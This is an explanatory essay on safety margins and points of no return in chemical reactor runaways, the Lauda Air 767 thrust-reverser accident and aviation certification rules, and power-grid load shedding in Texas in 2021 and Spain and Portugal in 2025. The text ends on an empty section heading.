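Water vapour normally carried heat out through the vent, so the stuck valve reduced cooling as well as trapping the gas. The CSB's tests showed that the sugar begins to decompose above 267 °F (131 °C), which is within the normal working range, and produces carbon dioxide. At 2:48, cooling water briefly slowed the temperature rise but could not reverse it. By then the reactor was apparently past the temperature of no return for that cooling system.

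The vent valve was designed to fail safe, with springs that would open it if the compressed air failed. Investigators never established why it stayed shut. They couldn't find the device that regulated its air supply. A fault in that device might have trapped air in the mechanism, which would have held the valve closed because the springs could open it only when the air pressure dropped.

Givaudan had set safe operating limits for the reactor at the vessel's rated maximums, 75 psi and 355 °F. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body that the CSB cites, defines such a limit as the value at which people stop trying to correct the problem and carry out actions chosen beforehand. If pressure approached the limit and nobody could control the reaction, staff were supposed to pull the fire alarm and evacuate. But the limits had no alarms, and key operations staff on duty knew neither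 the values nor the required response. They kept troubleshooting from a control room 40 feet away that could not withstand a blast. If somebody had pulled the fire alarm when the pressure reached 75 psi, everyone would have had about three and a half minutes to leave.

The reactor and the people near it thus had different points of no return. At 2:54 the equipment on the reactor probably could no longer save it, but the people still had time to get out. Every further minute spent trying to recover the batch used up time they needed to escape.

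The company also had years of warning. An overheated vessel burst at the same site in 2003 and killed a worker. In 2012, under a settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency, the company tested one recipe in a closed container, and the temperature and pressure rose sharply. It enlarged the relief systems on the two reactors that made that product but did not test other products because it assumed they were different. When it installed Reactor 6 in 2021, it copied another reactor's relief system, which it had never enlarged. Nobody on the design team knew about the 2012 results, and the company skipped a hazard analysis because the design was a copy.

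Stoessel (2020) argues in *Thermal Process Safety*, a lecture on three accidents from 1992, that what safety laboratories know must also reach the people who run the plant. Gyenes and Carson, in *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, trace runaway accidents mainly to poor management and poor understanding of the chemistry. A temperature of no return is a useful criterion only if somebody has measured it and the operators know it.

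The main US federal process-safety rules did not cover either company's process, because they apply only to listed chemicals and to flammable materials above set quantities. The CSB's 2002 study of 167 serious reactive accidents found that more than half involved chemicals outside the rules. The CSB asked both federal agencies concerned to extend their coverage and was still asking them to do so in 2026.

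### What each safeguard gives up

HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, links reaction hazards to operating procedures, alarms, trips, interlocks, relief systems and secondary containment. Plants usually arrange such measures to act in order of cost, starting with the cheapest to use, and most of the later ones reduce production. *Protection of Chemical Reactors Against Exothermal Runaway Reactions with Smart Overpressure Protection* (Schmidt, Biernath and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes existing devices as widespread but limiting for production.

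An **operating limit** keeps the process away from the dangerous region. Running the example reaction at 390 K instead of 400 K would double the TMR to about 80 minutes, but it would also roughly halve the reaction rate. A manufacturer can instead feed one ingredient in slowly. If a full batch could heat itself by 200 K, but no more than a tenth of it is unreacted in the vessel at any time, the temperature can rise by only about 20 K after cooling fails and the feed stops. T2 loaded all the ingredients for the first step at the start, so it had no feed to stop.

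**Alarms** cause less lost production, but people have to respond to them, and people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. In the example, an alarm at 405 K would sound about twelve and a half minutes after cooling failed and leave about ten minutes to restore it. An alarm at 411 K would mean that cooling alone was no longer enough. The CSB has recommended that Givaudan's caramel plants have automatic alerts at their safe operating limits. At Louisville's settings, such an alert could have got people out of the building but probably would not have saved the reactor.

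An **automatic trip** can shut off heat and feed and turn on full cooling without human action, but it spoils or delays a batch whenever a sensor is wrong. Reactor 6's controller switched from steam to cooling water based on temperature alone, so steam kept heating the vessel for about eight minutes after the vent closed, although the pressure was already above its target. A trip on high pressure would have ended the heating sooner, but nobody has shown that this would have been enough.

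A trip also has to leave the reactor in a safe state. At a chemical works near Seveso, Italy, in July 1976, workers interrupted a batch for the weekend by shutting off the steam and the stirrer. This did not make the reactor safe, because the vessel was still full of reactive material. The reaction ran away and a bursting disc ruptured (Salim and Sharratt, 2019, *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop*).

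If cooling can no longer catch up, the operators need to quench or dump the batch. Adding an equal weight of similar solvent at 300 K to the example mixture at 420 K lowers the temperature to 360 K, where each kilogram of the original mixture releases heat at less than a hundredth of the rate. The reactor has to run no more than half full to leave room for the solvent, so the plant loses half its capacity on every batch, as well as the whole of any batch it quenches. Morton International's dye reactor in New Jersey had no quench system in 1998, when a runaway there injured nine people.

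Operators may hesitate to destroy a batch that might still be saved. If a batch is worth $40,000 and an explosion would do $40 million of damage, dumping the batch is worthwhile whenever the chance of an explosion is above one in a thousand, even without counting deaths. An operator with a few minutes to decide cannot estimate a chance that small. It is therefore better for engineers to choose the dumping temperature in advance, and for managers to promise not to blame anyone who dumps a batch when it reaches that temperature.

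**Pressure relief** comes last, and it sacrifices the contents of the vessel. Reactor 6 had a rupture disk followed by a relief valve. A relief valve can keep some of the batch because it closes again when the pressure falls, while a burst disk stays open. But the valve's opening was only a third of the disk's area. The CSB calculated that the relief system needed to be four times larger, or that the plant could have removed the valve and relied on the disk alone. Lowering the disk's setting to 75 psi would have left little room for ordinary fluctuations, since T2 ran the first step at 50 psi. Each unnecessary burst would have wasted a batch.

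Pressure relief can also move the harm outside the reactor. At MFG Chemical in Georgia in 2004, a runaway reaction released toxic allyl alcohol vapour from an overpressurised reactor and sent 154 people to hospital. The CSB's remedy was a vent system that would contain the vapour, because venting it to the air would have protected the reactor but endangered people nearby.

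## Aircraft thrust reversers: prove recovery is possible, or prove the failure will not happen

T2's owners never heated their recipe far enough in the laboratory to find the reaction that destroyed their plant. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 767 airliner in the early 1980s. It opened a thrust reverser in flight and confirmed that pilots could keep control, but only at low speed with the engine idling. About ten years later, a reverser opened on a 767 at high speed and high power, and everyone aboard died. US regulations now let a manufacturer prove either that a crew can recover from this fault or that it will almost certainly never happen.

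### What a thrust reverser does

A jet engine drives an aircraft forward by blowing air backward. A thrust reverser redirects some of that air so that the engine slows the aircraft after landing or when the pilots abandon a take-off. On the 767, two sleeves around the engine slide back to uncover vanes that direct air from the engine's front fan out through the sides. Reversers help most on wet or icy runways, where the wheels have little grip.

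If a reverser opens in flight, the engine drags its side of the aircraft back and turns the nose towards that side. The redirected air can also disturb the flow over the wing and reduce its lift, so the aircraft rolls towards that side. The pilots cannot stop in the air, so they have to close the reverser or fly and land with it open.

A thrust reverser has to open quickly and push hard to be useful on a runway, but both qualities make it more dangerous in the air. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes this design problem in *Unwanted In-Flight Thrust Reversal of Turbojet Thrust Reversers* (2024), a circular for manufacturers.

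### Why engineers expected crews to recover

Before the 1991 Lauda Air accident, airlines had reported more than 100 in-flight reversals without a loss of control on a large airliner, according to the FAA's history of the accident, *Lauda Air Flight NG 004, OE-LAV*. But in *Criteria for Assessing Transport Turbojet Fleet Thrust Reverser System Safety* (1994), the agency counted about 200 reversals and four accidents that were probably related to them, including Lauda Air's. It blamed two of the others on pilot error. In the third, the aircraft had departed with a warning that its reversers were unlocked.

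Engineers also expected pilots to have more control at high speed, because an aircraft's control surfaces produce more force when air flows over them faster. They therefore concentrated on reversals during take-off and landing.

When Boeing certified the 767, thrust reversers were governed by section 25.933 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reversing systems*. It limited the engine to idle thrust during any reversal in flight. The manufacturer also had to show either that the reverser could close again or that the aircraft could continue to fly and land safely with the reverser in any position.

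Boeing opened a reverser at 220 knots with the engine idling, then landed with it still open. The FAA's history gives the altitude of this test as 12,000 feet, while the accident investigators give it as 10,000. Boeing submitted an analysis for the rest of the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes, and the FAA accepted it. Nobody tested the change from high forward thrust to high reverse thrust, because everyone assumed the automatic cut to idle would make it uneventful.

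### Lauda Air flight 004

On 26 May 1991 a Lauda Air 767 left Bangkok for Vienna with 223 people aboard. Almost six minutes after starting the take-off, the crew noticed an indication of a fault in a reverser's hydraulic system. According to their handbook, further failures might deploy the reverser in flight, but it listed no action for them to take. About nine minutes later the co-pilot exclaimed that the reverser had deployed. The aircraft was at about 24,700 feet and 78% of the speed of sound, with the left engine at climb power. The cockpit recording ended 29 seconds later as the aircraft broke up, and nobody survived.

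Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee reconstructed the flight partly from the memory of the left engine's electronic controller, because fire had ruined the flight data recorder (*Lauda Air B767 Accident Report*, 1993). The committee also needed to establish how much time the crew had to save the aircraft. In Boeing's first simulation, which assumed that the reverser reduced lift by 10%, the pilots had enough time to recover. This didn't fit the cockpit recording, in which a trained crew lost control.

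New wind-tunnel tests showed a loss of lift of about 25% with the engine at climb power and about 13% at idle. When Boeing added these figures to its simulator, its chief 767 test pilot could recover only by applying full opposite wheel and rudder within about four seconds. If he also cut the right engine to idle, he had about six seconds. Without prompt correction, the aircraft rolled at up to 28 degrees per second and banked more than 90 degrees within five seconds. The automatic cut to idle could not save the aircraft because the left engine took six to eight seconds to slow down.

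Unlike the Lauda crew, the test pilot also knew that the reverser would deploy, and ordinary training did not include full control movements at that stage of a flight. Even levelling the wings might not have been enough, because the simulated aircraft accelerated into a steep dive, and above about Mach 0.83 the pilot would lose roll control if he pulled out too hard.

The 25% figure is uncertain. The wind-tunnel tests took place at only Mach 0.3, and Boeing believed the loss on the accident flight was smaller because the jet of reversed air would shrink at high speed. This was an engineering judgement, and Boeing planned no high-speed tunnel tests to check it. If Boeing was right, the crew had somewhat more time. But the simulation with a 10% loss did not reproduce the accident, which suggests the true loss was larger.

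### Why the flight test missed the danger

On many older airliners, the reversed air mostly missed the top of the wing because the engines were well below the wing or on the tail, or because the reversers were well behind the wing's front edge. Boeing mounted the 767's engines on short supports, almost directly in front of the wing, to reduce drag. At high speed and power, air from an open reverser went over the top of the wing and destroyed some of its lift. At idle and 220 knots, the reversed air was too weak to reveal the problem.

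Higher speed gave the pilots more control, as engineers had expected, but it also came with a much larger disturbance that they had not accounted for. To find the worst condition, they needed to compare control with disturbance at each speed and power setting. The committee found that Boeing had not tested the high-speed case in flight or in a wind tunnel. A flight test at climb power might have killed the test pilots, but a wind-tunnel test would have put nobody at risk.

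The earlier reversals were weak evidence about the 767 for the same reason. Many had occurred on aircraft with three or four engines, where each engine supplied a smaller share of the thrust and affected less of the wing. Only two had occurred on the 767, according to the FAA's history, and in both only one of the two sleeves opened.

NASA later attached tufts to the wing of a DC-8 to make the airflow visible, then opened the inboard reversers in flight, which that aircraft's certification allows. As the pilots increased reverse thrust, the tufts showed a growing disturbance over the top of the wing.

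### A safety feature that could open the reverser

Two hydraulic valves had to act before a 767 reverser could open. An isolation valve kept hydraulic pressure out of the system during flight. A directional valve set whether the pressure would open or close the reverser, and a spring held that valve in the closing position.

On several 747 flights, badly adjusted sleeves had crept backward until the passing air pulled them open. Boeing therefore gave the 767 an "auto-restow" system. When sensors detected that a sleeve had moved, the system opened the isolation valve so that hydraulic pressure would push the sleeve shut. Opening that valve also removed one of the two barriers against a powered opening. If an electrical fault moved the directional valve while the isolation valve was open, the pressure would push the reverser open.

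Investigators found that this was possible. A short circuit between wires in the same bundle could supply 22.6 volts to the directional valve for one second, and one of the 599 valves tested had moved at 8.2 volts. Boeing could not show how far such a brief fault would move the reverser. Even without an electrical fault, dirt in the directional valve could open the reverser while the auto-restow system was running. After the accident, inspectors found that about 40% of the reversers they checked had auto-restow sensors out of adjustment, and these sensors could have triggered the system unnecessarily.

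The Lauda pilots had remarked that their warning kept coming on and off, possibly because the auto-restow system was operating repeatedly. But the committee never established a specific cause. The directional valve from the left engine was missing for nine months, and someone had partly dismantled and reassembled it before it was handed in for a reward. Mechanics had worked on the left reverser system 13 times since the previous August, most recently the day before the crash, but the committee found no maintenance action that explained the accident.

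The FAA still suggests that manufacturers consider an auto-restow system, but warns in its circular that a hidden fault in the directional valve could turn a command to close into a command to open. Engineers therefore have to analyse whether a recovery device could cause the failure it is meant to correct, as well as check that it works when needed.

### How aviation grades failures

Aircraft engineers sort failures into four main categories, with a stricter probability limit for each more serious one:

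| Category | Typical effect | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | No strict limit |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, or a crew less able to cope | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

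A failure counts as "extremely improbable" if its probability is below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. For a catastrophic failure, the manufacturer must also show that no single fault can cause it, however unlikely that fault is.

A reverser failure counts as recoverable if the aircraft is capable of "continued safe flight and landing". The FAA defines this as controlled flight and a safe landing at an airport, without serious injury and without requiring exceptional skill or strength. Pilots may use emergency procedures. By that standard, the test pilot's four-second recovery would be poor evidence that an ordinary crew could save the aircraft.

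The definition allows damage to the aircraft. A reversal that ruins a $10 million engine can therefore count as recoverable if everyone lands safely, although a loss of that size would be catastrophic under the US military's severity table.

### How the rule changed

The first American rules on reversers focused on prevention. In 1957 regulators required a positive lock or stop, and required the pilot to take a separate action to select reverse thrust. In 1959 they required reversers intended only for use on the ground to have a means of preventing accidental opening.

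Amendment 40, the text that applied to the 767, let the manufacturer show either that the reverser could close again or that the aircraft was controllable. A later version of the Code of Federal Regulations, probably Amendment 72, changed "or" to "and", so a manufacturer had to show both that a working reverser could close again and that the aircraft could fly safely with it open.

After the Lauda crash, many manufacturers could not honestly have claimed to meet the second requirement. A joint government and industry task force reported in March 1992 that most large twin-engined airliners, including the 767, were uncontrollable after an in-flight reversal. Of Boeing's models, it judged only the 707, the 727 and the early 737s controllable. The FAA reviewed the existing fleet under separate criteria. An aircraft passed if a crew could control a reversal or if a catastrophic one was extremely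 improbable.

In August 1991 the FAA ordered airlines to disable the reversers on their 767s, which removed the hazard but also a means of stopping on a slippery runway. Boeing then separated the opening and closing functions and rerouted and shielded critical wiring. In 1994 the FAA required a third lock on 767s with the same type of engine as the Lauda aircraft, and it later set similar requirements for the other engines.

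The regulation took much longer to change. The FAA proposed changes in the Federal Register on 8 December 2022 (*System Safety Assessments*, 2022) and published the final rule on 27 August 2024 (*System Safety Assessments*, 2024). The rule, Amendment 152, took effect on 26 September 2024, more than 33 years after the accident. It let manufacturers rely on prevention alone, as the fleet review had done since 1992. In its circular, the FAA acknowledges that some designs could not practicably have met the earlier requirements directly.

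### Proving that the crew can recover

Under what the circular calls the **controllability option**, a manufacturer has to show that the aircraft remains strong enough, can climb and cruise well enough, and responds acceptably to the controls. The evidence depends on how likely a reversal is:

| Chance of reversal per flight hour | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|
| More than 10⁻⁷ | Flight tests of handling, treating a reversal like an ordinary engine failure if it is the more serious of the two |
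| 10⁻⁷ or less, but more than 10⁻⁹ | Safe recovery after realistic pilot delays, by flight test, or by simulation or analysis checked against suitable data |
| Less than 10⁻⁹ | Reliability alone can be enough |

In the middle band, the aircraft must not stall, bank more than 60 degrees en route, or bank more than 30 degrees below 1,000 feet. It must also be able to climb to 1,000 feet above the ground and stay there. A manufacturer needs good evidence to claim that the crew will close the reverser again, because in-flight reversals have often damaged reversers.

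The FAA allows at least one second for the pilots to recognise the fault. If the autopilot is flying steadily in climb or cruise, the manufacturer has to allow another three seconds before any correction. Boeing's simulated 767 would have failed this test. It banked past 90 degrees within five seconds while rolling at no more than about 28 degrees per second, so it must have passed the 60-degree limit within four seconds, before the test allows any correction.

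These requirements would also have exposed the weakness in the original case, but only if applied at climb power. The 1981 tests could have met almost any limit on bank angle because the engine was idling.

### Proving that the failure will not happen

The **reliability option** suits an aircraft that a crew could not control if a reverser deployed in flight. The manufacturer has to show that such a deployment is extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause one. The analysis covers the reverser, its wiring and hydraulics, the cockpit levers, the sensors that detect whether the aircraft is on the ground, and maintenance. It also covers structural parts, so one broken bracket must not be enough to release the reverser. Engineers also have to separate or protect the locks so that fragments of a burst engine disc cannot disable them all.

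Under the **mixed option**, the manufacturer proves recovery for some parts of a flight and reliability for the rest. An aircraft might be controllable if a reverser opens in cruise, but not if it opens in the first three minutes after take-off. If flights last three hours, those three minutes are one-sixtieth of the flying time. A reverser that opened at a steady rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour would then cause an uncontrollable reversal at an average rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If the reverser were more likely to open during those minutes than in the rest of the flight, the true rate would be higher. The manufacturer would also have to show that no single failure could cause a reversal during those minutes.

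Airlines can also fly with a reverser locked shut, but the manufacturer has to show that the locking arrangement is at least as safe as the normal system, including after a part fails.

### Failures that nobody has noticed

A broken lock may have no visible effect while another lock holds the reverser shut. Engineers call this a latent failure. A system that appears to need two failures before the reverser deploys may then need only one more.

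The rule requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to limit how long they last. The circular suggests that the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could remain hidden should be at most 1/1,000. For example, if a lock breaks once in a million hours, mechanics would need to check it at least every 1,000 hours. If the remaining safeguards fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, multiplying that rate by 1/1,000 gives the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

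If just two failures would cause a catastrophic reversal on a new design, neither may go undetected or be allowed to continue for more than one flight. When an aircraft is one failure away from a catastrophic reversal, its pilots should normally get a warning and instructions for reducing the risk, such as diverting to another airport. The Lauda crew had a warning but no such instructions.

A fleet can also meet its average risk target while an aircraft with one broken lock flies at higher risk. The FAA's 1994 criteria therefore limited the risk on any aircraft with an existing fault to 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which is still a thousand times the average allowed for the fleet. The current circular keeps this limit as part of an alternative way to deal with latent failures.

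### Can anyone prove one in a billion?

No manufacturer can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by flying, because it would take about three billion hours without a reversal to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. By September 1991 the whole 767 fleet had flown 4.2 million hours, about one seven-hundredth of that.

Manufacturers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, and the result depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose the reverser opens only if two faults occur in the same flight hour, and each fault occurs in 3 × 10⁻⁵ of flight hours. If the faults are independent, the combined rate is about 10⁻⁹. But if one in a thousand cases of the first fault also causes the second, perhaps because the wires share a bundle, the combined rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times the target. An engineer who assumed independence would miss this even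 with accurate rates for each fault.

The FAA noted in 1994 that most of the systems involved in past reversals were supposed to need two independent failures before they could reverse thrust. In its data, 75 of roughly 140 reversals were attributed to component failures and 28 to maintenance errors. Its reviewers therefore required manufacturers to look for single causes that could produce both failures, and to justify the failure rates they used.

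Adding locks solves only part of the problem. Each lock is another device that mechanics must inspect and that can have a latent failure, so the 1994 document discouraged designs that met the target merely by adding redundant systems. Manufacturers also had to assess the risk that a lock would jam and keep the reverser shut on a wet runway.

Neither option is always safer. Proof of recovery protects passengers from unforeseen causes of a reversal, but only if the engineers found the worst condition. Proof of reliability can make an aircraft acceptable even if a reversal would make it uncontrollable, but its passengers have little protection if the analysis missed a common-cause failure. The 1992 task force wanted some of both, so even a controllable aircraft should be reliable enough to reach cruise without a reversal.

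### The comparison with the 737 MAX

A FlightGlobal article on Niki Lauda, the racing driver who founded the airline, compared the scrutiny of Boeing's assumptions and testing after the 1991 accident with the scrutiny of the 737 MAX. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall, so a protective feature had again created the danger.

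Boeing rated unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within about four seconds. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor fault, which also set off several other cockpit warnings. The tests were therefore easier for pilots than the real failure, as the reverser test at idle had been.

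The comparison is less exact for pilot reactions. The original case for the 767 rested mainly on the belief that a high-speed reversal would be mild, so nobody had worked out how fast the pilots would need to act. Lauda's co-pilot identified the fault immediately, but the crew had only seconds to correct it. The MAX crews had minutes, but they had to diagnose the fault amid conflicting warnings while the nose kept dropping.

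The FAA's reverser circular still relies on assumed reaction times of one and three seconds. It addresses some of the uncertainty by cautioning that the cockpit's reverser indicator may not be enough to alert the crew and by recommending that manufacturers consult pilots and human-factors specialists. It also suggests simulator training for reversals with unusual effects. But a recovery that works when the crew responds after four seconds does not protect a crew that needs ten seconds to understand its warnings.

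## Power grids: cutting off some customers to avoid losing the whole system

Many faults on a power grid develop too fast for a person to respond. Engineers therefore install relays, automatic devices that measure current, voltage or frequency and disconnect equipment when a reading passes a limit. Disconnecting a power station can contribute to a blackout, but engineers accept that risk because the station can usually run again within hours or days. If staying connected wrecked its turbine or main transformer, a replacement could take years, because manufacturers build most large ones to order.

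### How frequency shows the balance of supply and demand

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations have to supply what customers use from moment to moment. Most large generators are spinning machines that turn in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises.

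The initial rate of change after a sudden loss of generation is

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the shortfall in power and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid for most of the state. During an emergency in February 2021, its grid had between 254 and 349 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by the US energy regulator (FERC) and the organisation that sets grid reliability standards (NERC). With 300 gigawatt-seconds, a sudden loss of 2,300 megawatts (MW) would make the frequency fall by 0.23 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 59.3 Hz in about three seconds.

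ERCOT keeps at least 2,300 MW of fast reserves, enough to cover losing a nuclear unit and the next largest unit at the same time. Generators with spare capacity raise their output automatically within seconds, and a central control system then adjusts other stations. Operators can also start more stations or call on customers who have agreed to use less.

### Why protecting one machine can endanger the others

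The long blades of a steam turbine can vibrate strongly and develop fatigue cracks if the turbine runs at the wrong speed. This damage accumulates, so owners typically allow a turbine only a few minutes at low frequency before a relay disconnects it. Relays also disconnect a transformer if excess current overheats its insulation or a fault develops inside it.

Being disconnected is a safe state for the turbine, but it leaves the other generators to meet the same demand. The frequency then falls further, and more relays may disconnect generators to protect them, until the whole grid blacks out.

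Operators can stop this by disconnecting customers, which they call load shedding. If the frequency is falling slowly, they order local utilities to cut off a stated number of megawatts. If it is falling fast, relays at substations disconnect customers automatically. In Texas, some large users have agreed to be disconnected when the frequency falls to 59.7 Hz. At 59.3 Hz, relays cut off the first block of ordinary customers, which accounts for about 5% of demand.

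Overhead lines have another protection, automatic reclosing, because many of their faults are brief. Lightning or a falling branch can start an arc between a wire and its tower. A circuit breaker cuts the current, the arc goes out, and the breaker closes again, often in under a second. If the fault is still there, the breaker opens again. After a set number of failed attempts, it locks out and stays open until an operator decides the line is fit to use.

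Each failed retry is evidence that the fault will not clear by itself. Suppose 80% of faults are temporary and each retry has a 90% chance of clearing a temporary fault. The chance that a fault is permanent is then 20% before any retry, 71% after one failure, and 96% after two. Each retry also sends a large current through the fault, which strains equipment and can start a fire. Some utilities therefore turn off automatic reclosing in dry weather, although this means longer outages after temporary faults.

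### Texas, 15 February 2021

In February 2021 extreme cold froze equipment at Texas power stations and cut their supply of natural gas, while people used more electricity for heating. Just after midnight on 15 February, ERCOT's reserves fell below 2,300 MW. Over the next two hours its operators ordered one cut after another as power stations continued to fail:

| Time (am) | Event | Frequency (Hz) | Total cuts ordered (MW) |
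|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | First order to cut off customers | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | Second order | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | Third order | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:51 | Generators' nine-minute timers start | below 59.4 | 5,000 |
| 1:54 | Lowest point | 59.304 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | Fourth order; frequency then rises above 59.4 | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 2:00 | Fifth order | rising | 10,500 |
| 2:02 | Frequency back to normal | above 60.0 | 10,500 |

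The timers were on relays that would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, more than a quarter of what was running, after nine minutes below 59.4 Hz. The frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes 23 seconds, which left 4 minutes 37 seconds before the relays would have tripped.

If the 17,000 MW of generation had disconnected, automatic load shedding might not have saved the grid. ERCOT must have at least a quarter of demand set up to be cut off automatically, which was about 15,400 MW at that point. Even if every relay had worked, the demand cut could have been less than the generation lost. FERC and NERC say that only a detailed simulation could show how far a blackout would have spread.

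The automatic cuts also started at a lower frequency than the generators' timers. The frequency stayed between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz for the whole 4 minutes 23 seconds, so the timers were running, but the only automatic cuts were 276 MW disconnected by a few relays when the frequency came close to their setting. Otherwise the grid depended on people ordering cuts quickly enough.

Those orders took time to work. Recorded demand was no lower at 1:54 than at 1:50, when ERCOT ordered the 3,000 MW cut, and the last 5,500 MW of cuts were still taking effect at 2:02. An order given with only a minute or two left on the timers might have come too late, so the operators' point of no return probably came some minutes before the relays would have acted.

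Bill Magness, ERCOT's chief executive, said a statewide blackout could have taken weeks or longer to fix, according to Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021). Even the generating units that had shut down to prevent damage did not all return right away. T&D World's *ERCOT files preliminary report with Texas regulators on February extreme weather event* shows that 1,260 MW of capacity was still unavailable for frequency-related reasons at about 8 am the next day, some thirty hours after the lowest point.

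### The power came back, but people had died

The cuts continued for nearly three days and reached 20,000 MW on the evening of 15 February. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, in freezing weather. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, which also affected neighbouring states, and FERC and NERC link most of the deaths to power outages. The causes of death included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. Not all of the outages were ordered, because the storm also brought down power lines.

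ERCOT's operators had little choice about how much power to cut, because the power stations could not meet demand and a collapse would have cut off everyone, including the people who died. Operators and utilities had more choice about which customers lost power and for how long.

Load shedding is supposed to rotate, so that each neighbourhood is without power for only a short time. A house that becomes dangerously cold after eight hours without heating has a large time margin in a one-hour outage and none in a two-day outage. Someone who depends on an electric oxygen machine may have much less time, so a brief cut that other households recover from can be fatal for them.

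In Texas the cuts were too large to rotate properly. Utilities had to disconnect between 14% and 28% of demand on 15 and 16 February while protecting hospitals, police stations and the circuits reserved for automatic shedding. If these protected circuits left 55% of demand available for cuts, shedding 28% would mean keeping each remaining customer off about half the time, even with perfect rotation. In practice utilities also had to cut off circuits reserved for automatic shedding, which left less protection against another sudden fall in frequency.

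The cuts also worsened the shortage. Most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the lists of customers to protect, so load shedding stopped some of the equipment that supplied fuel to power stations. FERC and NERC could not establish how much gas was lost because of the cuts, since the weather was also cutting off power to gas facilities. A Texas law passed that June requires officials to map the electricity supply chain, identify critical gas facilities, and hold load-shedding drills in summer and winter. It also requires utilities to tell customers how to apply for protected status.

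The Texas outage was recoverable if an analyst counts only the grid, which ERCOT restored, but not if the analyst also counts the people who died. The EU AI Act refers to "irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, which leaves room for argument about which of these losses matters. Counting only the grid would also hide the value of prevention. About 81% of the freeze-related generator outages happened at temperatures above the units' stated cold-weather design limits, and regulators had recommended better winter preparation since 2011.

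### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Load shedding helps when demand exceeds supply, but continental Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because the voltage rose too high. A panel of grid operators and regulators reconstructed the failure for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, in the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

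Alternating current delivers energy, but it also moves some energy back and forth between the supply and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines. Engineers call this exchange reactive power. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces a surplus of reactive power, which raises the voltage unless generators or other equipment absorb it.

Around midday, power and voltage on the Iberian grid began to oscillate. The French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations, partly by reducing Spain's exports to France. But their changes also left some lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose. It was still within the permitted range, which in Spain could extend to 435 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal. Spain's higher limit left little room before relays would disconnect generators.

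The grid then collapsed in 24 seconds:

| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

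The three large disconnections came to 2,010 MW. The continental European grid keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so it should have been able to cover the lost power. But the disconnected generators had also been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the remaining generators, and their relays disconnected them in turn.

Spain had coils called shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. By 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and staff had to connect the rest by hand, which took too long to prevent the collapse. Many wind and solar plants didn't respond to voltage changes because they kept reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. Some conventional power stations also provided less voltage control than Spain's rules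 required.

Automatic load shedding operated in both countries once the frequency fell, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers probably raised the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. FERC and NERC had similarly said that automatic load shedding in Texas might have caused local overvoltage and disconnected more generators.

The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects claims that too much renewable energy or too little energy stored in spinning machines caused the blackout. The expert panel found no single cause. It couldn't explain why some generators had disconnected beforehand, because their fault records were missing or inadequate, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

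The panel found that many protective relays had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Incentives may be part of the problem. A generator's owner pays for damaged equipment but bears little of the cost of a national blackout, so the owner has reason to disconnect early.

Data centres create a similar conflict when they disconnect from the grid to protect their computers. In 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert after large customers cut their demand within seconds, too fast for operators to respond, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how roughly 77% of the data-centre demand NERC examined would behave during a disturbance.

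### Restarting a dead grid

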